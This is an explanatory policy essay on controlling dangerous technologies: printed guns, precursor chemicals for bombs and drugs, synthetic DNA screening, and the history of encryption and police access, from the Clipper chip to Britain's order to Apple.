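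The rule had a fair chance of working because regulating kit sellers could limit the supply of ghost guns. One company, Polymer80, dominated the business, and it closed in 2024 after a series of lawsuits. Several cities, including Baltimore, have since reported finding fewer ghost guns, although gun crime was falling overall.

Computer files have no such choke point. When an American group published a design for a printed pistol in 2013, people downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department had it taken down. Copies have circulated since. Governments can still punish people who make printed guns or share the designs, and the updated agreement in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* prohibits making 3D-printed guns and possessing or distributing material for making them. Governments can also regulate ammunition and factory-made parts,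 much as they control the ingredients of explosives. Printed guns have so far appeared in only a small share of shootings. In the United States, that may be mostly because ordinary guns are easy to get.

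## Controls on the ingredients of explosives and drugs, 1970 to today

When many people can make a dangerous product, governments can try to control its ingredients. Regulators call such an ingredient a precursor if it also has lawful uses. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser, but bombers have used it in some of the worst homemade bombs. Pseudoephedrine clears blocked noses, and illegal laboratories turn it into methamphetamine. Honest buyers vastly outnumber criminal ones, so a good control has to stop a few people without causing the rest much trouble.

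Precursor laws control the ingredients of explosives and drugs, a step earlier than Britain's factory licences of 1875, which covered finished explosives. They are a form of avoidance that denies people what a harmful act requires and, like other such measures, they work best at a choke point.

### From warnings to bans

Governments have six main tools, from the mildest to the most severe:

| Tool | How it works |
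|---|---|
| Seller awareness | Police or trade associations teach shops which products criminals want and what suspicious buying looks like. |
| Reports | Sellers tell the authorities about suspicious orders, thefts and losses. |
| Records | Buyers show identification, and sellers write down who bought what. |
| Licences | The authorities check buyers and their reasons before they can buy. |
| Dilution | The public can buy only a weaker or altered form that is harder to misuse. |
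| Bans | Only businesses and other approved users can buy the chemical. |

The milder tools are cheap, but they rely on sellers to notice suspicious customers and act. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), which covers drug precursors, counts 324 reports of suspicious transactions in the EU in 2023. That year, authorities made about 1,900 seizures of chemicals diverted from legal trade. Three countries received about two thirds of the reports, and seven received none. Sellers in those seven probably had some suspicious customers too, so many sellers must either not know the rules or not follow them.

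### Homemade bombs

In August 1970 opponents of the Vietnam War blew up a van full of explosives outside Sterling Hall at the University of Wisconsin, killing a researcher. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes this as the first major American attack with homemade explosives. That October, Congress began to require federal licences for companies that made, imported or sold commercial explosives, and barred people with felony convictions from buying them. Because the law came after the bombing, it cannot explain why the bombers made their own explosives.

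In April 1995 a truck bomb made with ammonium nitrate destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. In 2011 a Norwegian extremist bought the same chemical by pretending to be a farmer. His bomb killed eight people in Oslo, and he then killed 69 more in a shooting on the island of Utøya. A stricter fertiliser law might have prevented the Oslo bombing, but it would not have prevented the shooting.

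The United States has struggled to keep controls on precursors in place. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security started a programme that made high-risk chemical sites protect their stocks against theft and attack. Congress failed to renew the programme's legal authority before it expired in July 2023, so the department could no longer enforce the standards. In 2008 Congress told the department to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate. The department proposed to register buyers and sellers but had not finished the rule by 2018.

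The European Union went further, and since 2014 its rules have by default banned sales of certain explosives precursors to the general public, though member states could choose licences or registration instead. Regulation 2019/1148, which replaced these rules in 2021, is stricter and also requires businesses throughout the supply chain to report suspicious transactions. Belgium and France have bans, while Denmark and the Netherlands issue licences, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). The Commission began evaluating the regulation in 2025 and consulted the public from March to June.

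### What the attack data can show

The National Academies compared four ways to control sales in shops and online: a ban, licences, a register of purchases, and voluntary measures on top of existing rules. None was clearly best. A stricter rule would block more bombers but cost more in lost sales and give bombers more reason to switch to something else. The committee lacked the data to weigh these effects and asked the department for a fuller analysis.

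The committee was more confident that controls on a single chemical would fail. In Northern Ireland, the authorities restricted individual chemicals in response to particular attacks, but the Provisional IRA changed its methods and did as much damage as before. The committee therefore listed 28 chemicals and advised governments to review the list regularly.

Even a good list would leave large gaps, because most explosives incidents in the United States involve commercial explosives, gunpowder or the powder in fireworks, which people can often buy legally. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombs, which killed three people and injured more than 260, contained powder of this kind.

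Large bombings are also too rare to show whether a law works. The attacks in Wisconsin in 1970, at the World Trade Center in 1993 and in Oklahoma City in 1995 average about one every nine years. If such attacks happened at random at that rate, about one decade in three would pass without any, even if governments did nothing. The ten years without a large bombing after the chemical-site programme began are therefore weak evidence that it worked. Records of smaller attacks don't solve the problem, because the National Academies found the data sparse and the terms inconsistent.

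The effect of the EU's rules is also hard to judge. Terrorists used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, all after the first rules took effect, but nobody knows how many other attacks the rules prevented. Early evidence suggested that they reduced the amount of precursors on sale and helped the authorities investigate suspicious cases, with some harm to industry and users. Some EU countries also send test buyers to shops to see whether staff follow the rules. Officials can track the results between attacks, but the results don't show whether the rules prevent bombings.

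### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Drug controls are easier to evaluate because drug use is common, so a shortage soon affects prices, hospital records and drug tests.

In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that had supplied more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by 50 per cent, and admissions for drug treatment by 35 per cent. Methamphetamine use among people arrested fell by 55 per cent, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially, so the benefit was mainly to health.

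The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen. If hospital admissions halved at once and then rose steadily back to normal over eighteen months, the shortage prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions (18 × 0.5 ÷ 2). That is a large benefit from closing two suppliers, but much smaller than the benefit of halving admissions permanently.

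Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, had earlier argued that evaluations should measure this total benefit rather than the size of the initial drop, and should also consider the burden on businesses and patients. Sellers may need to keep records for decades, even though illicit drug makers may find another source within a year or two.

Their own check of other data gave mixed results. In San Diego the share of arrested men who tested positive fell from 41 per cent in 1994 to 29 per cent in 1996, which fits a shortage, but their price data showed no increase in 1995. The lack of a price increase is not a strong objection to Dobkin and Nicosia's result, because a four-month spike could easily disappear in a coarser series.

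### Limits on cold medicine

Most controls are less severe than closing two suppliers. Between 2004 and 2006, for example, 35 American states limited sales of cold medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Shops had to keep these medicines out of customers' reach and limit how much each person bought. Most states also made buyers show identification, and many made shops keep a logbook.

The number of laboratories was already falling nationally, so *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that introduced limits at different times.

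The laws cut the number of laboratories police discovered by about 36 per cent. The true fall may have been slightly larger, because some police forces used the logbooks to find laboratories. Most of the laboratories that closed were small, so production capacity fell by only about 26 per cent. Closing even small laboratories was worthwhile, because they can catch fire and leave toxic waste behind.

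But the study found no rise in the drug's price and no change in arrests or in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals. Users apparently got methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico were rising at the time. Small American laboratories supplied about 35 per cent of the methamphetamine that Americans used in 2004. Cutting that supply by 26 per cent would reduce the total by only about 9 per cent (0.26 × 0.35), even if no other supplier made up the loss. The workplace tests could rule out only changes larger than about 10 per cent, so use may have fallen slightly.

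Methamphetamine producers had already adapted to several earlier laws. In 1988 Congress regulated bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine powder but not finished medicines, so producers turned to tablets. Later laws covered more kinds of tablet but exempted some packaging, and producers switched again. By 2004 states were regulating the cold medicine people bought at pharmacies, and the burden had moved from a few chemical companies to millions of patients.

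### Cunningham's studies

The most optimistic evidence comes from twelve studies by James Cunningham and colleagues, which cover 26 regulations in the United States, Canada and Mexico. They use monthly or quarterly data to predict what would have happened without a regulation, allowing for trends and seasons, and then test for a sudden change when it took effect. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, reviews the results, which include these:

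| Measure | Drug | Change that followed |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on bulk chemicals, 1989 | Methamphetamine | Hospital admissions in California fell 35% |
| The same law | Heroin | Purity fell 40% and the price rose 93% |
| US controls on ephedrine tablets, 1995 | Methamphetamine | Hospital admissions fell 48% in California and 71% in Arizona |
| US retail limits, 2006 | Methamphetamine | No detected change in laboratory seizures in Oregon or Mississippi |
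| US controls on sodium permanganate, 2006 | Cocaine | Purity fell 35%, the price doubled and the number of past-year users fell 32% |
| Closure of one Mexican importer, 2007 | Methamphetamine | Treatment admissions fell 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas |
| Mexican ban on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, 2008 | Methamphetamine | Treatment admissions fell 15% in Mexico, with no clear change in Texas |

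The largest effects came mostly from measures aimed at wholesalers and importers. Rules for shops did little to reduce drug use, though some state rules cut the number of laboratories. Closing a Mexican importer whose owner allegedly brought in pseudoephedrine illegally had a larger measured effect than banning the chemical a year later. But the ban followed several other Mexican controls, so there may have been little left to block.

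If these results are right, governments can reduce drug use for years without imprisoning more people. The drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins, who wrote the 2003 critique with Peter Reuter, said one of the cocaine studies was either wrong or the most significant drug policy paper of the century.

There are good reasons to doubt parts of this evidence. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian coca field to an American street, yet the studies find that prices and purity changed almost as soon as the rules did. Cunningham attributes this to producers keeping no stocks of the chemicals. Giommoni finds this hard to believe for cocaine and heroin, but more plausible for methamphetamine, which has a shorter supply chain.

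Other events coincided with the regulations. Colombia changed its drug policy in 2006, and by 2009 its cocaine seizures had risen by 60 per cent. In 1989 the Colombian and American governments cracked down on cocaine just as the first US precursor law took effect. Reuter and Caulkins point out that emergency visits linked to heroin and marijuana fell by about a third afterwards, although a shortage of ephedrine could hardly have caused the drop.

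The Canadian results are inconsistent. Methamphetamine in the United States became purer after two Canadian regulations in 2003 and less pure after a third in 2004. In Canada, hospital admissions rose by about 20 per cent after two of the three regulations. Cunningham's team also dated the start of Mexico's controls to November 2005 in two papers but to January 2005 in another, where the earlier date matched a sharp change in the data.

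The American results for the 1990s are the most convincing, because Dobkin and Nicosia found much the same for 1995 with different methods. The cocaine results are much less certain. Cunningham's team reports that the sodium permanganate rule had an effect for up to eight years, but it is hard to separate the effect of one regulation over that long a period from everything else that affected the cocaine trade.

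### Why most shortages end

A shortage ends when producers find another supplier, another chemical or another place to work. Each takes time and money, so shortages last longer when the ingredient is harder to replace. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine were good targets because making them requires a complex industrial process that only a few large plants carried out. Dobkin and colleagues note that the other ingredients of methamphetamine have many substitutes and lawful uses, so controlling them would probably achieve less.

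Even this choke point did not last, because large Mexican producers moved to a different precursor after the United States and Mexico tightened their controls. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* reports that most methamphetamine in the United States came from this source by 2010, and that the number of samples police seized rose by 75 per cent between 2014 and 2019. The drug became less potent soon after Mexico's controls began, but these producers eventually sold it in larger amounts and at high purity. They might have expanded anyway, but the controls gave them a strong reason to find a substitute and removed some of their smaller competitors.

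Something similar may have happened in the Czech Republic, where home laboratories had long used pseudoephedrine from medicines. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found that production shifted towards organised crime around the time the government tightened its limits, with no clear fall in harm.

### Designer precursors in Europe

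European drug makers now often use chemicals that are not yet on any control list. These "designer precursors" are close relatives of controlled chemicals, and their only known uses are research and getting around the law. They appeared around 2010, and by 2023 they made up about 90 per cent of the key drug precursors that authorities seized in the EU. Seizures do not measure the whole market, but the shift is too large for changes in policing alone to explain.

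The EU has mostly banned these chemicals one at a time. In late 2013 it listed APAAN, a designer precursor for amphetamine, and seizures of it dropped sharply. By 2018 drug makers were using a related chemical, and before the EU had listed it, they moved to another. Listing a chemical can easily take a year, and the European Commission says criminals need less time than that to design a replacement.

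In December 2025 the Commission proposed to ban whole families of related chemicals, with exceptions for research. The United States, Canada, Mexico and China already have similar rules. In March 2024 members of the UN drugs commission also voted to control several relatives of listed chemicals, although no one had detected most of them in illegal production. This approach should make substitution harder, but a chemist can still look for a route that uses chemicals outside the family.

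In November 2026 two committees of the European Parliament backed the proposal by 85 votes to four. They also want online marketplaces to check that sellers have authorisation before their listings appear, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). The Parliament cannot begin negotiations until the member states' governments agree on their position.

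The EU is still adding individual chemicals to its list. Controls on nine more took effect on 18 September 2026, after the EU's drugs agency assessed the chemicals (EUDA, 2026). Drug makers use eight of them to make synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants. In 2023, police dismantled 53 sites that produced these drugs.

The existing rules put a modest burden on industry as a whole. About 4,000 companies, more than 90% of them small or medium-sized, hold licences or registrations. The Commission estimates that these companies spend about €22.5 million a year on forms in which customers state how they will use the chemicals. Criminals are turning to designer precursors, so this paperwork increasingly covers chemicals they no longer need. The proposal would therefore also simplify the rules for legal trade.

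### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The same idea underlies controls on the computing chips used for AI and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Laboratories buy custom-made DNA online for ordinary research, but someone could also use it to help make a dangerous virus. Suppliers that screen orders check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of known threats.

Screening by suppliers of synthetic DNA was voluntary in the United States until recently. On 5 November 2026 the government announced that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on an article in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but objected that it covers only federally funded researchers.

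Congress would have to pass a law to extend screening requirements beyond federal grantees. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that the text of such a law already exists. Britain, the EU and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American purchasing rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

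Synthetic DNA looks easier to control than fertiliser because making it takes specialised equipment and relatively few companies sell it. Benchtop machines could weaken that advantage by letting laboratories make their own DNA, so the American policy also covers sales of the machines.

As with bombs, nobody can judge screening by counting attacks, because biological attacks are so rare, but realistic tests can show how well suppliers screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in such tests. It also calls for DNA to stay cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers.

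The US standards institute NIST must oversee the new policy, but the government has not given it enough extra money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks screening is necessary but only one tool among many, because people can obtain a dangerous pathogen in other ways. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

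## Strong cryptography and police work, 1976 to today

Governments can restrict fertiliser and cold medicine because people have to get them from a supplier. Encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, is harder to restrict because anyone with a computer and published instructions can use it. It is mainly a defence against crime, since banks, hospitals and phone owners rely on it to keep thieves out, but it protects criminals from the police just as well.

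### How strangers can share a secret

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to write in cipher had to share a secret key beforehand, so armies and embassies sent keys by courier. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which described how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper heard everything they sent.

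Suppose Ana and Ben openly agree to use the numbers 5 and 23. Ana secretly picks 3, works out 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 10. Ben secretly picks 7, does the same with 5⁷ and sends Ana 17. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret. If "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23, they get the same answer:

17³ mod 23 = 10⁷ mod 23 = 14

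They can now use 14 as a key. The eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 10 and 17, but needs the 3 or the 7 to calculate the key. With numbers this small she could try every possibility. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or other mathematics that is equally hard to reverse, and nobody has published a practical way to recover the secret numbers on an ordinary computer.

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a system that gives each user a public key and a private key. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can unlock it.

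With end-to-end encryption, the keys stay on the users' devices, so the company that carries the messages cannot read them. By default, Apple encrypts data in iCloud, its online storage service, but holds the keys, so it can unlock an account for the police. If a user turns on Advanced Data Protection, the keys for most data stay on the user's devices, though Apple still holds those for mail, contacts and calendars, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

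An employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, tried to slow publication in July 1977 by warning a professional society that publishing such research might break arms export laws. By then Diffie and Hellman's paper was in libraries around the world, and MIT later mailed the Rivest paper to thousands of people who had read about it in *Scientific American*. Governments could not recall these papers, just as a developer cannot recall an open-weight AI model. Secrecy would probably not have worked for long anyway. Mathematicians at the British agency GCHQ had made the same discoveries between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret, but the Americans made them independently within a few years.

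### The restrictions of the 1990s

American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to export it. In the early 1990s they could easily get permission only for products with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher read a message encrypted with Netscape's export software after trying possible keys for eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so nobody could have done the same to the 128-bit keys in the software Netscape sold to Americans.

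In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, and federal authorities spent about three years investigating whether he had illegally exported munitions. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. MIT Press had printed the program's code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers abroad later scanned a printed edition to rebuild the software.

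The Clinton administration tried a compromise in April 1993. It proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but leave the police a way in. This is known as key escrow, and it was meant to work as follows:

1. Every chip had its own permanent key. Two government agencies each held half of it.
2. For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key.
3. The chip sent an "access field" along with the call. This contained the chip's serial number and the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key.
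4. Police with a warrant could record the call, read the serial number, get both halves of the permanent key and unlock the conversation.

A chip would decrypt a call only if the access field looked valid. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip checked this with a checksum of only 16 bits, so about one random access field in 65,536 (2¹⁶) would pass. Blaze's equipment took about 42 minutes on average to find one. The users could then talk with strong encryption while the police got an access field that was useless to them.

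A 42-minute wait before a phone call is inconvenient, and the government could have used a longer checksum. A bigger problem was that criminals could encrypt a message with another method first. Few customers wanted a phone whose keys the government held, and the government bought most of the devices.

By the late 1990s, US export rules on encryption were mainly hurting American companies. A 1999 survey found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government had moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and in January 2000 it began to allow exports of mass-market products with keys of any length after a review.

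Determined users could get strong encryption throughout the 1990s, but the restrictions still had an effect because most people used whatever came with their computer or phone, which for years was weak encryption or none. This helped intelligence agencies and police, but it also made ordinary users easier to rob. Some of the damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers found that more than a third of secure websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick some browsers into using it.

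### "Going dark"

The question returned when strong encryption became the default. In September 2014 Apple began to encrypt iPhones so that it could not unlock them, and by April 2016 WhatsApp had end-to-end encryption for a billion users. The FBI's director, James Comey, warned that the police were "going dark", meaning that they could no longer read messages they had the legal right to read.

The longest series of data on this comes from American courts, which must report their wiretaps to Congress each year. In 2005 police met encryption in 13 state wiretaps and no federal ones, and they could read the messages every time, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2005*. A decade later, The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) used the figures for 2015 to argue that the FBI was exaggerating. The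 Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* and the office's reports for 2023 and 2024 look very different:

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Wiretaps that met encryption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 22% |
| 2024 | about 2,280 | 608 | 27% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30% |

In 2025 officials could not decipher 486 of the 525 encrypted wiretaps, or 93 per cent. The number of encrypted taps fell that year only because police tapped fewer people. Figures for a single year can be misleading, since state cases rose from 146 in 2018 to 343 in 2019 and fell to 184 in 2020, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2021). But the change since 2015 is far larger than these yearly swings.

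According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *FAQs*, the reports exclude foreign intelligence surveillance, conversations that an informant agrees to record, and most devices that log only the numbers dialled. They also don't cover seized phones or stored data that police get from companies. Prosecutors supply the encryption figures, and in 2025 they sent nothing for 329 of the wiretaps. Encryption appeared in 37 per cent of the other 1,406. A federal study found that reporting was full of inaccuracies and had not kept up with new technology, according to The Markup's *Federal Study Acknowledges Failures in Police Surveillance Oversight* (2021).

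The largest gap in the figures is probably the wiretaps that police never request. A wiretap cost $92,963 on average in 2025, and a detective who knows that a gang uses an encrypted app has little reason to ask for one. The figures could therefore considerably understate how much encryption hinders police. But a wiretap that encounters encryption may still pick up ordinary calls, and police had arrested 5,633 people by the end of 2025 as a result of that year's wiretaps.

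The FBI's own numbers have been unreliable. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) reported that a senior FBI official admitted the bureau had done a "really bad job" of collecting data. The bureau later claimed that encryption had kept it out of 7,775 phones in one year. In 2018 it admitted that it had miscounted, and the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

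In 2011, Kenesa Ahmad and Peter Swire, the legal scholar who argued that publishing code helps defenders, gave the best-known reply, calling the present a "golden age for surveillance". A detective in 1990 could tap a suspect's phone, but could rarely find out where the suspect had been on a given evening or list everyone the suspect had contacted that year. Phone companies and apps now record much of this metadata, meaning information about a communication other than its content. People also keep photos, searches and old messages in online accounts that companies can open.

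Swire and Ahmad are probably right that police now have more evidence overall, but the new evidence does not always replace what police have lost. Metadata can place a suspect at the scene of a murder, but it can't show what two people agreed to smuggle, or whether a picture shows child abuse. It also helps most with careless suspects. Police have much more information about most people than they had in 1990, but less chance to hear careful criminals planning.

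### Getting in another way

Police have adapted mainly by obtaining messages at the points where they are not encrypted. The recipient has to be able to read a message, so police can get it from an informant or a seized phone. By 2020 more than 2,000 American police agencies had bought tools to extract data from phones.

These tools do not always work quickly. After a gunman and an accomplice killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock the gunman's phone. It dropped the case the next March because an outside company had found a way in. After a Saudi officer killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019, the FBI needed more than four months to open his phones. Investigators then learned from them that he had been in contact with al-Qaeda for years. If a plot were still under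 way, people could die during a delay that long.

Lawful hacking means breaking into a suspect's device with legal permission. In 2015 the FBI seized a website for sharing child abuse images and kept it running for 13 days while it hacked visitors' computers to identify them. The FBI hacked more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries under one warrant. By 2017 the operation had led to about 900 arrests worldwide, and police had identified or rescued about 350 abused children.

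But the site also kept distributing abuse images while the government controlled it. Several judges held that the warrant was invalid, though appeal courts mostly let prosecutors use the evidence. In at least one case, prosecutors dropped charges rather than disclose how the hack worked. Lawful hacking also gives governments a reason to keep software flaws secret instead of having them fixed, and criminals may find the same flaws. Some governments have used commercial spyware against journalists and opposition politicians.

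Even so, hacking has the advantage of being harder to use on a whole population than access built into every phone, because each target takes effort.

### The criminal phone networks

Drug gangs bought special phones from companies that promised secrecy. But police who got into one company's system could read the messages of thousands of criminals at once.

| Network | How police got in | Reported scale | Early results |
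|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat, 2020 | French police put software on the phones | About 60,000 users | 6,558 arrests and nearly €900 million seized or frozen by June 2023 |
| Sky ECC, 2021 | Belgian, Dutch and French police broke into the service | About 170,000 users | 48 arrests and 17 tonnes of cocaine announced in Belgium in the first days |
| ANOM, 2018 to 2021 | The FBI secretly ran the company and received a copy of every message | About 12,000 phones | More than 800 arrests, 8 tonnes of cocaine and 250 guns |

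The police benefited when users switched networks. Many EncroChat users moved to Sky ECC, and after that network closed in March 2021, the number of active ANOM users rose from about 3,000 to 9,000. Investigators also read about planned murders in time to warn or protect people. Britain's National Crime Agency said it had averted more than 200 threats to life through EncroChat.

The arrests did not create a lasting drug shortage. EU countries seized a record 419 tonnes of cocaine in 2023, and the drug remained cheap and pure. Later criminal networks have tended to be smaller, and some criminals use ordinary free messaging apps, whose operators don't store readable messages.

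Defendants have challenged this evidence in many countries. France cited national defence in refusing to explain how it had hacked EncroChat, and without that explanation it is hard for a defendant to show that a message is incomplete or wrongly attributed. English courts generally exclude intercepted calls, but in 2021 the Court of Appeal allowed the EncroChat messages because police had copied them from the phones' storage rather than in transit. In April 2024 the EU's highest court held that prosecutors could obtain such data from another member state, but that courts must exclude evidence on which a defendant cannot comment effectively if it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings. Most convictions have stood. Australia's parliament passed a law in 2024 confirming that police had obtained the ANOM messages legally.

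### The case against built-in access, and the reply

In 2015 fifteen computer scientists, including Diffie, Rivest and Blaze, published *Keys Under Doormats*, a report that raised three main objections to proposals for guaranteed police access. First, modern systems discard each temporary key after use, so that a thief who steals a phone or server cannot read old messages. Guaranteed access would require someone to keep those keys. Second, building in access makes systems more complicated and adds flaws, as happened with the Clipper chip. Third, whoever holds the keys for millions of people becomes a very valuable target.

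They also asked which governments would have access. A company that unlocks messages for Britain will find it hard to refuse China or Saudi Arabia, which have courts and warrants too.

In 2018, two GCHQ officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, proposed an alternative in which a messaging company could silently add the police to a conversation as an extra participant, leaving the encryption intact. According to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, they also argued that criminals would not just switch services once they knew about such a scheme. EncroChat's history gives this argument some support, since its users kept buying phones from similar companies even after police had broken into earlier ones. But the proposal requires the company to deceive its users about who is in the conversation, and anyone who gained control of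 that function could use it to spy on them.

Governments reply that the alternatives leave victims unprotected. In May 2015 two men attacked an event in Garland, Texas. One of them had exchanged 109 messages with a terrorist overseas that morning, and FBI director James Comey testified seven months later that the bureau still could not read them. Nobody knows whether the messages would have revealed accomplices, and all such cases share this problem.

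The argument against strong encryption is strongest in child abuse cases. Companies that can read their users' messages compare images with a database of known abuse material and report matches. Each month, British police arrest about 800 people for online child abuse and protect about 1,200 children, and many of these investigations start with a company's report. In the United States, reports to the national clearing house fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, after Facebook Messenger began to encrypt chats by default. Part of the drop came from a change that let companies combine related reports, but the number of reported incidents still fell by about 7 million.

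The number of reports of child abuse material is a poor measure of how many children are abused. When Facebook examined two months of its reports in 2020, copies of six videos made up more than half of the material. Encrypted services can also act on users' complaints and suspicious patterns of contact. WhatsApp made more than a million reports in 2023 without scanning encrypted messages. Some offenders who would once have been caught will still escape, and campaigners for encryption should accept that this is a real harm.

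Scanning messages on the phone before they are encrypted is meant to avoid the choice between strong encryption and police access. Matching copies of known images of child sexual abuse produces few errors, but recognising new images or an adult's attempt to groom a child is much harder. If a scanner wrongly flagged one innocent message in 1,000 and checked a billion messages a day, it would produce about a million false alarms daily. Apple announced a system for matching known images in 2021, but abandoned it after researchers objected that the same software could search for anything a government wanted.

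### Salt Typhoon

*Keys Under Doormats* was mostly a prediction, but the telephone network provided a real test. Since 1994, an American law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, has required phone companies to build in the ability to tap calls for the police.

In autumn 2024 American officials revealed that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American phone companies. The White House eventually counted nine. The hackers got into systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps and took the call records of more than a million people, many of them around Washington. They also captured calls or texts of fewer than 100 people, most of them in politics or government. According to press reports, they obtained an almost complete list of the phone numbers under Justice Department surveillance, which would let China see which of its spies the Americans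 had found.

Something similar had happened in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when unknown intruders used the interception functions in Vodafone's network to tap the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister.

These cases are good evidence that large companies cannot reliably keep foreign intelligence services out of interception systems, but weaker evidence of how much harm the 1994 law caused. Phone companies carry ordinary calls unencrypted, so hackers who controlled their equipment could have stolen calls and records anyway. The interception systems mainly gave hackers the list of surveillance targets and a convenient way to listen. Apple has also held the keys to most iCloud accounts for well over a decade, with no publicly known theft of those keys.

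In response, the American cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians in December 2024 to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. The FBI, which had complained about end-to-end encrypted apps for ten years, also recommended encrypted messaging, though it prefers a kind that companies can unlock when served with a warrant.

### Britain's order to Apple

A month after that advice, the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to open iCloud accounts. It used a "technical capability notice", which can require a company to maintain the means to help investigators. Court documents confirmed that the order covered users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users. It said existing users would have to turn the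 feature off, but had set no deadline by late November 2026.

Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders* reports that Britain dropped its original demand after pressure from the United States, then issued a new notice for British users only, which Apple challenged in July 2026. The American digital rights group EFF (2025) argued that narrowing the demand did not improve it.

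On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a British court for national security cases, confirmed that the notice exists. The government had argued that even admitting this would damage national security, but the judges disagreed, partly because officials had evidently already briefed newspapers about the notice. They have not decided whether it is lawful, and a hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

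Martin quotes the government's argument that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". But a search warrant for one house does not make every other house easier to enter. The government adds that Apple has helped the police for years and only needs to remain able to do so. That is true of accounts with ordinary protection, but for accounts with stronger protection, Apple would have to start holding keys that it does not have now.

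The order's benefits are impossible to judge because the government has not published how many investigations Advanced Data Protection obstructed. Criminals can stop using iCloud backups or switch to another service, so the order will probably work best against people who never thought about encryption, most of whom had not turned on Advanced Data Protection.

### The European Union

In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap on police access to data, which covers data retention, interception and decryption. The Commission planned to study technical options for access to encrypted data in 2026 and to provide Europol, the EU's police agency, with better decryption tools from 2030. Using those tools is a form of lawful hacking, while the options to be studied in 2026 depend on finding a method of access that does not weaken security for everyone, which most cryptographers think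 is impossible.

The EU's bigger dispute is about its child abuse regulation, which critics call "Chat Control". The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan even encrypted messages. That demand has largely collapsed. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an interim law adopted in July 2026 lets companies scan messages voluntarily until April 2028 but expressly excludes end-to-end encryption. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan messages.

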